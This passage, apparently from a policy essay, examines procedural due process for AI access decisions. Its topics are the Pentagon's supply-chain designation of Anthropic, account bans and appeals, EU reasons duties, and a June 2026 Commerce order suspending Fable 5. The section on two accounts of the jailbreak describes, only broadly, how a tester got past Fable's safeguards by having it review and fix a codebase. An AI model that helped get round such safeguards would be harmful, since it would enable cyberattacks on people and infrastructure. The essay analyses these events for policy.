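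The test resembles the earlier threshold formula. More procedure is justified if the errors it prevents would do more harm than the burden it imposes. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw pointed out in 1976 that this leaves out dignity. The test's inputs are also hard to measure. The two sides in *Mathews* proposed error rates from 3.3% to 58.6% for the same benefits programme. The low figure was the overall reversal rate, and the high one counted only decisions that people had pursued to a late stage of appeal.

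### A score that nobody could check

A chance to answer does little good if nobody can explain the decision. Houston's school district rated teachers partly by using software from SAS, a private company, to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test scores. Teachers could lose their jobs if the software scored them poorly. SAS kept its code and formulas secret, and the district conceded that nobody could independently verify a teacher's score.

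A teacher could therefore go to a hearing, call witnesses and still be unable to show that a data-entry mistake or a bug in the code had made a score wrong. The district also would not recalculate just one teacher's score, because correcting it could change other teachers' scores.

In 2017 a federal judge ruled that the teachers' due process claim could go to trial. The judge thought SAS could keep its trade secrets, but that a public agency might then have to stop using the scores for high-stakes decisions. The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify. The case is a limited precedent because it never reached trial, but the judge's solution would work for AI too. A developer that can't reveal how its filter works can still use it to select cases for review, and base any ban on evidence the user can see and dispute.

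### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

The leading recent American dispute about notice and AI concerns the government's treatment of a developer, Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's terms for the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could not see the Department's prompts or enforce the terms through the software.

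In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. Whether a vendor should limit lawful government use is a separate question from how the government may respond to such limits.

On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, the Department would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The first threat treated the company as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential to national security. Anthropic publicly refused on February 26.

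The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced on X that the Department would designate the company, and that no military contractor could do business with it. "This decision is final," he wrote. Under Secretary Emil Michael's memo explaining why Anthropic was a risk is dated three days later. Anthropic received formal notice on March 4. That same morning, Michael emailed the company about a draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

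Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in separate courts. According to Lawfare, the only publicly known earlier use of either law was a 2025 order against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties.

| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice to the company | Not required by the statute | Normally 30 days, with a chance to respond, unless the matter is urgent |
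| Court | District court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Result | Struck down on August 27 | Upheld on September 25, two to one |
| Ruling on due process | Notice and a chance to answer had to come first | They could come afterwards |

### The San Francisco ruling

Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Hegseth had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in a post. Michael wrote in a memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press." The government argued that it would have taken the same action over the contract terms alone. But those terms had been in place for two years, during which the Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance and praised its product.

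Lin then applied the three factors. The government had damaged Anthropic's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work, and under American law that combination requires due process. Anthropic estimated that it could lose several billion dollars in 2026.

The risk of error was high because Michael had made a basic mistake about the technology. The memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Department has deployed it. Any change requires a new version, which the Department tests before it replaces the old one. Anthropic could easily have explained this, but it did not see the memo until after it had sued.

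On the government's interest, Lin accepted that some emergencies justify acting before giving notice. For example, if officials warn a suspected terrorist group before freezing its bank account, the group may empty it. There was no comparable emergency here, and the Department controlled when it would deploy any future model. Secrecy did not justify the lack of notice either, since the government later filed its entire record on the public docket. Lin concluded that the Department should have notified Anthropic, disclosed the unclassified material it relied on and allowed at least a written reply. The D.C. Circuit had already required those steps for companies labelled as Chinese military contractors and for alleged foreign terrorist organisations.

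Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Lin also blocked the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

### The appeals court's ruling and the dissent

The D.C. Circuit had been less sympathetic from the start, refusing in April to suspend the designation while the case was pending. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court comparing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing military procurement during a war.

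Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes Judge Gregory Katsas's September opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. Katsas held that the 2018 law covers anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever their motive. Each time Anthropic trains a new version of Claude, it shapes what that version will do, and the Department would eventually need new versions. Katsas also found that the Department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on AI policy.

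The majority held that any mistake in giving notice was harmless. The Department sent Anthropic its supporting material on March 19, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth refused on June 3 to reconsider, so the court thought an earlier chance to respond would have made no difference. It also held that the Constitution allowed the Department to act first and hear from Anthropic afterwards because of the need for speed.

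Judge Karen Henderson's dissent was entirely about the meaning of "supply chain risk," according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a trade group that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Henderson noted that "manipulate" appears in the statute alongside words such as "sabotage," and took it to mean deliberate subversion by deception. On that reading, the law would not cover a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

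Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws and partly different orders. The government-wide ban was not before the D.C. Circuit, and the designation it upheld covered only the Department's own procurement, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). But the judges also disagreed about how much a hearing could have achieved. One letter from Anthropic could have corrected the Department's fear of a remote off switch, if that was its main concern. A hearing would have been much less useful if the problem was Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term, because nobody disputed that it had refused.

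Lin's reasoning seems stronger on the narrow question of procedure. The Department allowed itself up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, so it could probably have spared two weeks for an exchange of letters. The later chance to respond was also worth less than it sounds, because the official who reconsidered the decision had publicly called it final. In the government's favour, a wartime department may have good reason to immediately stop signing new contracts, even if removing existing software takes months.

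Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that it "receives less procedural protection than purported foreign terrorist organizations." The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. Morse based this on a small sample, three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings in the executive's favour. The government had also appealed Lin's preliminary injunction from March, and the parties agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

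### When an AI company bans a user

Constitutional due process in the United States binds governments, not private companies, so Anthropic's customers can't make the same argument against Anthropic. They would depend on whatever procedure the company chose to offer.

Anthropic and OpenAI both let users appeal a ban, usually through an online form or a support request. This gives users a chance to answer, but often without knowing what specifically they are accused of. The notices that banned users post online tend to cite a general breach of policy without identifying the conversation or behaviour behind it. A penetration tester who receives such a notice can only guess which of several hundred exploits led to the ban.

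Anthropic reports that it banned about 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, received about 52,000 appeals and reversed about 1,700 bans. That is 3.3% of appeals and about 0.1% of all bans. Neither percentage shows how often the bans were mistaken, because many of the accounts probably belonged to spammers and fraudsters, who lose nothing by appealing, while some honest users no doubt went to a competitor instead. A low reversal rate, like the approval rates for warrants, also doesn't show how carefully the reviewers looked. Anthropic could estimate how often it bans accounts by mistake by giving a random sample of bans, including ones nobody appealed, to reviewers who don't know the original decision.

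Promising human review is not enough if the reviewer only confirms the software's decision. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court examined how Uber had deactivated drivers it suspected of fraud. European data protection law restricts the use of software alone to make important decisions about people, and Uber said its staff had been involved. The court found that staff involvement in several of the decisions was little more than symbolic. Because the law protects individuals, it would not cover a company such as the twelve-person firm.

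### Europe's duty to give reasons

The European Union's Digital Services Act regulates online services such as social networks and marketplaces, and has applied in full since February 2024. A hosting service that removes a user's post or suspends an account must normally tell the user the facts it relied on, the legal rule or contract term it applied, whether it used automation, and how to challenge the decision. Larger platforms must also give users at least six months after a decision to complain through a free internal system, and can't leave complaints entirely to software.

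A user who is still unhappy can go to an independent dispute body that a national regulator has certified. The platform has to take part in good faith, but it doesn't have to accept the outcome. Platforms pay most of the fees, and users pay little or nothing.

| Who reviewed the decision | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms' own complaints systems, EU, over about two years | 165 million | About 30% |
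| Outside dispute bodies, cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, first half of 2025 | Over 1,800 | 52% of closed cases |
| Anthropic, appeals against bans, second half of 2025 | About 52,000 | 3.3% |

The first two rows are European Commission figures. The ninefold difference between Anthropic's figure and the platforms' doesn't measure their relative accuracy, because a dispute about one removed post is very different from an appeal against a ban for fraud. The outside bodies' figure also needs careful interpretation. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, reported in 2025 that it had overturned more than three-quarters of about 1,500 decisions, but in many of those cases the user won by default because the platform never supplied the disputed content.

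The user also chooses the dispute body, so a body that often sides with users can expect more business. This incentive resembles the one Gujarat's auditors faced, and random assignment would remove much of it.

The Act still shows that companies can give reasons on an enormous scale, and that reviewing decisions turns up many mistakes. But lawmakers wrote it for services that store and share what users post, and it is unclear how much of it covers an AI model that answers questions. Even if read broadly, the Act might not help the twelve-person firm, because the duty to give reasons applies when a service restricts an existing user, and the firm is applying for access it has never had.

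### How much procedure the firm should get

A developer can still use the three factors as a guide, even though no court would force it to. The firm's interest is substantial but not overwhelming, because it would lose the contracts that require exploits but could still use the public model for other work. If the developer shared the refusal with other developers, as some vetting proposals suggest, the firm might lose access to every leading model and much of its business. In Anthropic's case, too, the label did much more damage because it affected dealings with others.

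The risk of error is high because the reviewer has a thin file on an unfamiliar firm. The likely mistakes, such as calling the wrong department or confusing the firm with another of the same name, are also easy to correct in writing.

Giving a firm two weeks to reply while its application is pending places an unusually light burden on the developer, because the firm has no access yet and the wait puts nobody in danger. Waiting two weeks before suspending an existing user is riskier, because a criminal could use that time to finish an attack.

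In an invented example, a developer plans to refuse 1,000 applicants, 200 of whom are honest. It sends each applicant its reasons and considers a written reply, which costs $150 per applicant. This corrects 120 of the 200 mistakes, at $1,250 per correction. Offering a video hearing to everyone still refused costs $1,500 per applicant and corrects another 20 mistakes, at $66,000 per correction. If a wrongful refusal costs an honest firm $20,000 in lost work, only the written stage is worth the money.

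The letters would also give dishonest applicants another chance to lie. If four of the 800 gained access by lying, the letters would be worthwhile only if each did less than about $560,000 of harm, and an attack on a hospital could easily do more. The reviewer should therefore ask for evidence they can check and give little weight to a well-written explanation.

Even the letters would look like a waste to a developer that counted only its own costs, since it pays the $150 while the firm suffers the $20,000 loss. That is a good reason for a regulator, or a government buying the model, to require the letters.

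Under these assumptions, users should get more procedure when a decision would harm them more, and the timing of that procedure should depend on how dangerous it is to wait.

| Decision | Before it takes effect | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse an application | Specific reasons and two weeks for a written reply | Review by someone new, on request |
| Suspend a user over suspected misuse | Nothing, if waiting would be dangerous | Reasons within a day and a decision on the user's reply within a week |
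| Ban a user permanently and tell other developers | Reasons, a summary of the evidence and a live conversation | Review by an outside body |

### Reasons that don't help attackers

Developers worry that explaining a refusal will teach criminals how to avoid the next one. The danger is real, because a group could submit 20 fake applications, compare the explanations and gradually learn what a convincing application looks like. The Digital Services Act's right to reasons does not extend to people who post deceptive commercial content in bulk.

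Developers can usually tell an applicant which facts need explaining without revealing how they found them. If a developer writes, "We could not confirm your contract with the hospital," an honest firm can respond, while a criminal learns only that the developer checks contracts, which the application form already implies. The developer doesn't have to mention that the firm's web address was nine days old. However, withholding that detail denies an honest firm that has just changed its name the chance to explain it.

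Courts have developed ways to handle secret evidence that are better than giving no reasons at all. When the US Treasury froze the assets of Al Haramain, an Islamic charity in Oregon, it disclosed only one of its three reasons. A federal appeals court ruled in 2012 that this violated due process. The court suggested the government could have provided an unclassified summary or let a lawyer with a security clearance see the evidence.

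In some British national security cases, a security-cleared special advocate reads the secret evidence and challenges it on behalf of the person it is used against, but normally can't discuss the case with that person after seeing it. An advocate who learns that a witness saw the suspect in Leeds one day can't ask the suspect where they were that day. Britain's highest court ruled in 2009 that people under control orders, which restricted the movements of terrorism suspects, must be told enough about the allegations to give their advocate effective instructions.

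An AI developer could borrow the idea for permanent bans. Someone other than the developer would assign an outside security expert, bound to confidentiality, to read the whole file, including the signals the developer withholds from the user, and argue the user's case. This would be too expensive for every refused application. It would also work only if the user knew roughly what the developer thought they had done.

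## Emergency and national-security orders

If someone is using the twelve-person firm's account to break into a hospital, there is no time to exchange letters, so the developer should cut off the account first and investigate afterwards. Governments claim a similar power over entire models, and in June 2026 the US government used it against two Anthropic models.

### Acting first and listening later

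In 1908 the US Supreme Court considered a Chicago ordinance that let health inspectors seize and destroy rotten food without a hearing. Inspectors had demanded 47 barrels of poultry from a cold-storage company, which insisted the meat was fine. The Court upheld the ordinance. People could fall ill while the company argued its case, and if the inspectors were wrong, the company could sue them later.

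The same reasoning can justify suspending an AI model. Suppose officials estimate a 20% chance that a new jailbreak gives attackers something they can't get elsewhere. If it does, leaving the model online will cause $100 million of damage a day. Suspending the model costs users $10 million a day in either case. The suspension prevents an expected $20 million of damage a day, so it is worth the cost. If a week of testing lowers the probability to 2%, the suspension prevents only an expected $2 million of damage a day, and each further day brings an expected net loss of $8 million. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why emergency suspensions need prompt review.

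American courts place a fairly complete set of limits on orders they make without hearing the other side. To get a temporary restraining order this way, an applicant must swear to specific facts showing that it will suffer immediate and irreparable harm before its opponent can respond. The order must explain that harm and why the opponent received no notice, and it goes on the court's record. It lasts up to 14 days, and a judge needs a good reason to extend it for another 14. The opponent can ask the court to lift it on two days' notice. Applicants must also normally put up money to compensate the opponent if the order turns out to be wrong. The federal government is exempt from this rule, so it has less reason to be careful.

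Wiretap law has an emergency procedure too. If agents learned that the drug ring was about to kill an informant, they could tap the bookkeeper's phone at once, but they would have to apply to a judge within 48 hours. If the judge refused, the law would treat the recordings as illegal.

Time limits are easy to defeat when the official who holds a power can also renew it. An American national emergency lapses after a year unless the president continues it. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, during the hostage crisis, and presidents renewed it every year for more than four decades. Time limits are more effective when someone else has to agree to the renewal. In 2015, part of the Patriot Act, a surveillance law passed after the September 11 attacks, was about to expire. Edward Snowden had revealed two years earlier that the government was using it to collect Americans' phone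 records in bulk. Congress refused to renew the provision unchanged and ended the bulk collection.

### Nuclear secrets with no expiry date

The Atomic Energy Act put no time limit on the secrecy it imposed on nuclear information after the Second World War. Some of that information deserved protection, because details of a working bomb or of how to make its fuel could have saved another country years of work. But Soviet spies had obtained much of what they needed during the war, even though the Manhattan Project was already restricting what each scientist could know, so the law came too late to protect that information. The law also strained relations with Britain, according to Issues in Science and Technology. British scientists had helped build the American bomb, and Britain went on to test its own in 1952.

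Withholding information can also reveal a secret. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard began urging colleagues to stop publishing research on nuclear fission, and some journals eventually held papers back. Igor Kurchatov and other Soviet physicists noticed the absence of papers, took it as confirmation that a bomb was possible, and pressed Moscow to act. An emergency order against an AI model has a similar weakness, because attackers can infer from a sudden shutdown that there is a jailbreak worth looking for.

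The law did harm at home too. It gave the government a monopoly on nuclear fuel, which kept private companies out of nuclear power until Congress relaxed the rules in 1954. It also cut off legitimate research, and secrecy helped officials pursue the scientists who had campaigned for civilian control.

In March 1979 the government used the same law to stop a left-wing magazine, The Progressive, from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The author, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had worked from unclassified sources and interviews. The judge reasoned that wrongly allowing publication could help bring about a nuclear catastrophe, a far greater harm than wrongly restricting the magazine's freedom to publish. Under that reasoning, the government hardly needed to show that the article was dangerous. The court's order lasted six months, until a newspaper published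 similar information and the government dropped the case.

### The 18-day suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, along with Mythos 5 for vetted users, as VPNCentral's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive* reports. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff.

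Anthropic couldn't reliably determine its users' nationalities, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone. If the twelve-person firm had been using one of them to test a hospital's systems, it would have lost access that evening, even if all its employees were American.

The letter was confidential, but Bloomberg published it on June 16. A week later Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's, but did not ease the restrictions on Fable 5. The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, so a small firm that tests hospitals would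 probably not have been among them.

Commerce lifted the restrictions on both models on June 30. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, and access began to return on July 1. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had been working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. That term is so broad that other developers have little idea what they would have to fix.

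### Two accounts of the jailbreak

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's side, as given by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. By his account, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had shown that it could get past Fable's safeguards. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, and accused the company of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety." On this account, the government issued the order reluctantly, as a last resort.

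Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the danger and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which it said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. It also said that testers, including the US and British governments, had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, no developer could release a model.

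Both sides agreed that somebody had found a way around the safeguards, but they disagreed about how much it added to what attackers could already do, which testers can measure. Anthropic's later tests supported its own account, but they were not independent. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies its computing, so it probably had little to gain from exaggerating. Anthropic trained a new filter before Fable returned, perhaps because the flaw was serious, or perhaps only because that was what it took to end the order.

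It is also unclear whether Anthropic had any warning. If Sacks is right that officials first asked the company to act, it had some notice and a chance to respond, even if the letter was abrupt. A dated written request would have shown whether officials gave that notice.

### Is using a model an export?

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can use to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence to export something. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation that usually precedes a new rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has often used such letters to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, and that public rules often follow. The Anthropic letter, by contrast, applied to nearly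 everyone who wasn't American.

Its legal basis was narrower than that. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The letter did not identify any military-intelligence use of the models, or explain why the rule should cover a Canadian at a legal software company. Commerce also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

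The larger dispute is about what counts as an export. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. If Anthropic gave a foreign engineer a copy of Fable's weights, the numbers that make up the model, this rule would probably apply. But an ordinary user sends a question to Anthropic's servers and gets an answer back, while the weights stay on those servers.

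BIS had long said that this kind of remote use was not an export. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions on cloud software, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that were still on the bureau's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The bill would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

The government could reply that using a model can amount to acquiring it. A foreign laboratory can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process known as distillation. Anthropic itself has complained about Chinese companies doing this. But Harvard Law Review points out that programmers can also reconstruct something like a program's source code from the finished program, yet export rules don't treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

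Rozenshtein suggests that the government could make a better argument that some of a model's answers may themselves be controlled technology. If Fable wrote code for a cyberattack, sending that code abroad might count as an export. This argument fits the danger more closely, but it would more naturally justify controlling particular answers than banning every foreign user. To justify the ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak for narrower controls to work, which was the point in dispute.

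The part of the order covering foreign employees with access to the weights therefore seems to have the strongest legal basis. It did little about the jailbreak, and Rozenshtein warned that such a control could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix it.

Congress has also exempted export controls from the usual law for challenging agency decisions. A company can still argue that Commerce exceeded its powers, as Legion LegalTech did, but it can't use that law to argue that the decision was unreasonable. Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, which removed much of the reason for a court to rule on that argument.

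### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed a gentler order. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to create a classified set of tests for the cyber capabilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects government networks, decides which models have crossed that threshold.

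The order also directs the agencies to design a voluntary framework that lets developers ask whether a model they are building is covered. Developers can let officials examine a covered model first, for as long as 30 days, and only then share it with other trusted partners. They can also work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

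An unsigned draft from May had allowed the government up to 90 days for review, according to BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, and some in the industry wanted 14. With a median of 49 days between major releases in 2026, a lab might have finished its next model before a 90-day review ended. Even 30 days is a substantial wait if the developer can't do its own testing at the same time.

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. That clause limits only its own section and doesn't affect Commerce's powers under other laws. The department used one of those powers to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic less than two weeks later. As is usual for executive orders, the order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer can't use it to challenge the NSA's classification of its model.

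The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the scheme could help agencies find dangerous capabilities before criminals do, but also that a voluntary review misses any developer that declines to take part, and that collecting sensitive details of many models in federal systems would create an attractive target for hackers. The review may be less voluntary for some companies than for others. TechTarget questions whether a developer that sells to federal agencies, or is bidding for a contract, could comfortably refuse.

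### A rulebook that few people have read

The administration finished the framework by its August 1 deadline. Two days later, it would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). On August 4, officials presented the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies.

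Most of what outsiders know about the rulebook comes from unnamed sources. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that it covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose national-security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said neither term was clearly defined. Open-weight models appear to be exempt. Developers should submit models that are nearly ready for launch, and officials from different agencies will review them. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments that log access in detail, and the developer's own employees have limited use of them. Limiting employees' use could be valuable because several of 2026's worst incidents involved models that companies were using or testing internally.

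On September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other groups asked the president to publish the framework. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some parts, but wanted to see the framework's standards, requirements and structure. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner listed the questions it left open, and apparently remained so in early December.

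The White House has been more open about a separate voluntary accord it reached with six companies in September. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that on December 3 the White House published deadlines for SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By December 31, each company should form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, the companies should set minimum internal standards for those controls, and they also aim to have held a review by independent board members. The schedule has no deadline for the auditors to finish. Each company will also hire its own auditor, an arrangement that was the central weakness of the old system in Gujarat.

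### How much secrecy an emergency can justify

There is a good case for letting officials act fast and in private. A jailbreak may fit in a single message, and nobody can take it back once it is posted on a public forum, whereas a developer can restore a suspended model within a day. If the jailbreak enables attacks on hospitals or power grids, the harm could be grave. If the thresholds for intervention were public, a developer could tune its model to score just short of the point at which the NSA steps in, and a foreign government could learn which attacks American officials fear most. Companies may also show more to reviewers who promise confidentiality.

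Favouritism is hard to rule out when officials make decisions in private. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber capabilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, celebrated the June order. This raises the suspicion that officials were punishing the company, but doesn't prove it. On the day they eased the restrictions on Mythos 5, officials also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. If Commerce had published a standard, outsiders could check whether it had treated the two companies alike.

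Secrecy also helps large companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the August briefings. A small lab that doesn't know the rules can't design a model to meet them, and its customers may prefer a rival that seems to have the government's approval.

The arguments for secrecy are convincing for the details of a jailbreak, the test questions and perhaps the exact threshold. They don't justify keeping the public from knowing who decides, how long an order can last or how to challenge one. Wiretap law, for example, is public even though suspects aren't told that they are being tapped.

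Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed something closer to that model on June 10, two days before the letter. His essay "Policy on the AI Exponential" called for mandatory outside testing in four areas, including cybersecurity and biological weapons. The essay said the government "should have the power to block or deter deployment" if the tests found unacceptable risks, as quoted in the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*. Amodei also wanted "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions."

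Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The worry is reasonable, since a $2 million round of tests would be trivial for Anthropic but would take a tenth of a start-up's $20 million budget. Limiting the tests to models above a capability threshold would spare most small developers, and a public fund could pay for the others' tests. The proposal still has an important advantage over the June order, because an outside test would come before the government's decision.

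### A timetable for an emergency order

Congress could leave the power to act immediately in place and attach fixed deadlines to it. The 14-day limit in the schedule below comes from restraining orders. The other deadlines are estimates of how quickly people could do the work.

| Day | What the law would require | Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A named official signs an order stating the danger, the legal standard and whom it covers | June 12 | Lutnick signed a letter that gave no details of the danger |
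| 1 | The developer gets the evidence, including enough to reproduce the jailbreak | June 13 | Anthropic had reported receiving only verbal evidence |
| 3 | The government publishes the order and its reasons, without the details of the jailbreak | June 15 | An official had confirmed the letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16 |
| 7 | Independent testers report on what the jailbreak adds to attackers' existing tools | June 19 | Commerce and Anthropic were in private talks |
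| 10 | A federal judge hears both sides, in private where necessary | June 22 | No court had heard the case, and a customer sued the next day |
| 14 | The order expires unless the judge renews it, once, for up to 14 days | June 26 | Commerce eased the restrictions on Mythos 5 but not on Fable 5 |
| 28 | The order ends | July 10 | Commerce had already lifted it, on June 30 |

The standard of proof should rise as the order gets older. On day 0, officials would need reasonable grounds to believe that the model gives attackers serious help they can't get elsewhere, and that the harm could come before a hearing. To renew the order on day 14, they would have to show that this was more likely than not, since they would have had time to test it.

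Without a renewal, the June order would have ended only four days sooner. The technical review could have made a bigger difference. If testers had confirmed by June 19 that other public models could do the same things, Commerce would have had little reason to keep Fable offline for another 11 days. If the testers had found that Sacks was right, Anthropic would have found it much harder to call the order a misunderstanding. The evidence due on day 1 would also have helped Anthropic start on a fix. If the order had been required to state whom it covered and why, it might have exempted the foreign engineers who could work on that fix, instead of leaving them to wait two weeks.

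Seven days may be too short for a difficult test, so a body outside the government and the company should choose the testers in advance and give them security clearances. The testers should have no stake in the developer or its competitors. If their results are inconclusive, the judge could renew the order once to let them finish.

A stricter time limit has its own risks. An attacker might wait for the order to expire, and officials might exaggerate a danger to win a renewal. They might also let an order lapse and issue a new one the next day, so the law should bar a second order based on the same facts. If a model is still dangerous on day 28, the government would need a public rule that applies to every developer with a similar model. Mayer Brown notes that BIS could already do this through a holding category for newly controlled technology. Items normally stay in that category for a year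 unless BIS extends the period or gives them a permanent classification.

The timetable should also give the developer's customers a chance to respond. The twelve-person firm isn't a party to the order and knows nothing about the jailbreak, but it knows that a hospital is waiting for test results. It should be able to send the judge a short written statement before day 10 and ask for a temporary exemption to finish work that a hospital has confirmed is urgent.

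## Checking use that the public cannot see

The twelve-person firm could object if an emergency order cut off its model, but it would not know if one of the developer's employees searched its past requests for a client list, or for a flaw that a hospital had not yet repaired. Notice and hearings only help people who know that somebody has acted against them, so secret use needs checks that don't depend on a complaint.

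American surveillance law shows how hard it is to check use that the public cannot see. A group of lawyers, journalists and human rights organisations challenged Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which they believed let the government listen to their calls with people abroad. In February 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed the case by five votes to four because the challengers couldn't prove that anyone was listening. That June, documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed how the NSA used Section 702.

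### What Section 702 permits

Congress passed FISA in 1978 after learning that the government had spied on civil rights activists, anti-war protesters and political opponents, as Goitein (2026) recounted in Senate testimony. Ordinary FISA surveillance requires the foreign-intelligence court to approve each target, but Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, does not. Once a year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send the court a description of the information they want and their rules for choosing targets and for storing and searching messages. If the court approves, the agencies can choose targets for up to a year and require American phone, email and cloud companies to hand over the targets' communications.

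Every target must be a foreigner whom the agencies reasonably believe to be abroad. ODNI, the office that coordinates American intelligence agencies, reported about 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 268,590 in 2023 (*Annual Statistical Transparency Report*, 2026). Very few people learn that the government has used FISA material against them. In 2025 it gave notice in six criminal proceedings that it intended to use certain FISA information.

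When an American writes to a target, the agencies collect that message too. They can search the collection for the American's name or email address without a warrant. The FBI receives data only on targets relevant to its full national security investigations, about 3% of all targets. Its staff need specific facts suggesting that a search will find foreign intelligence.

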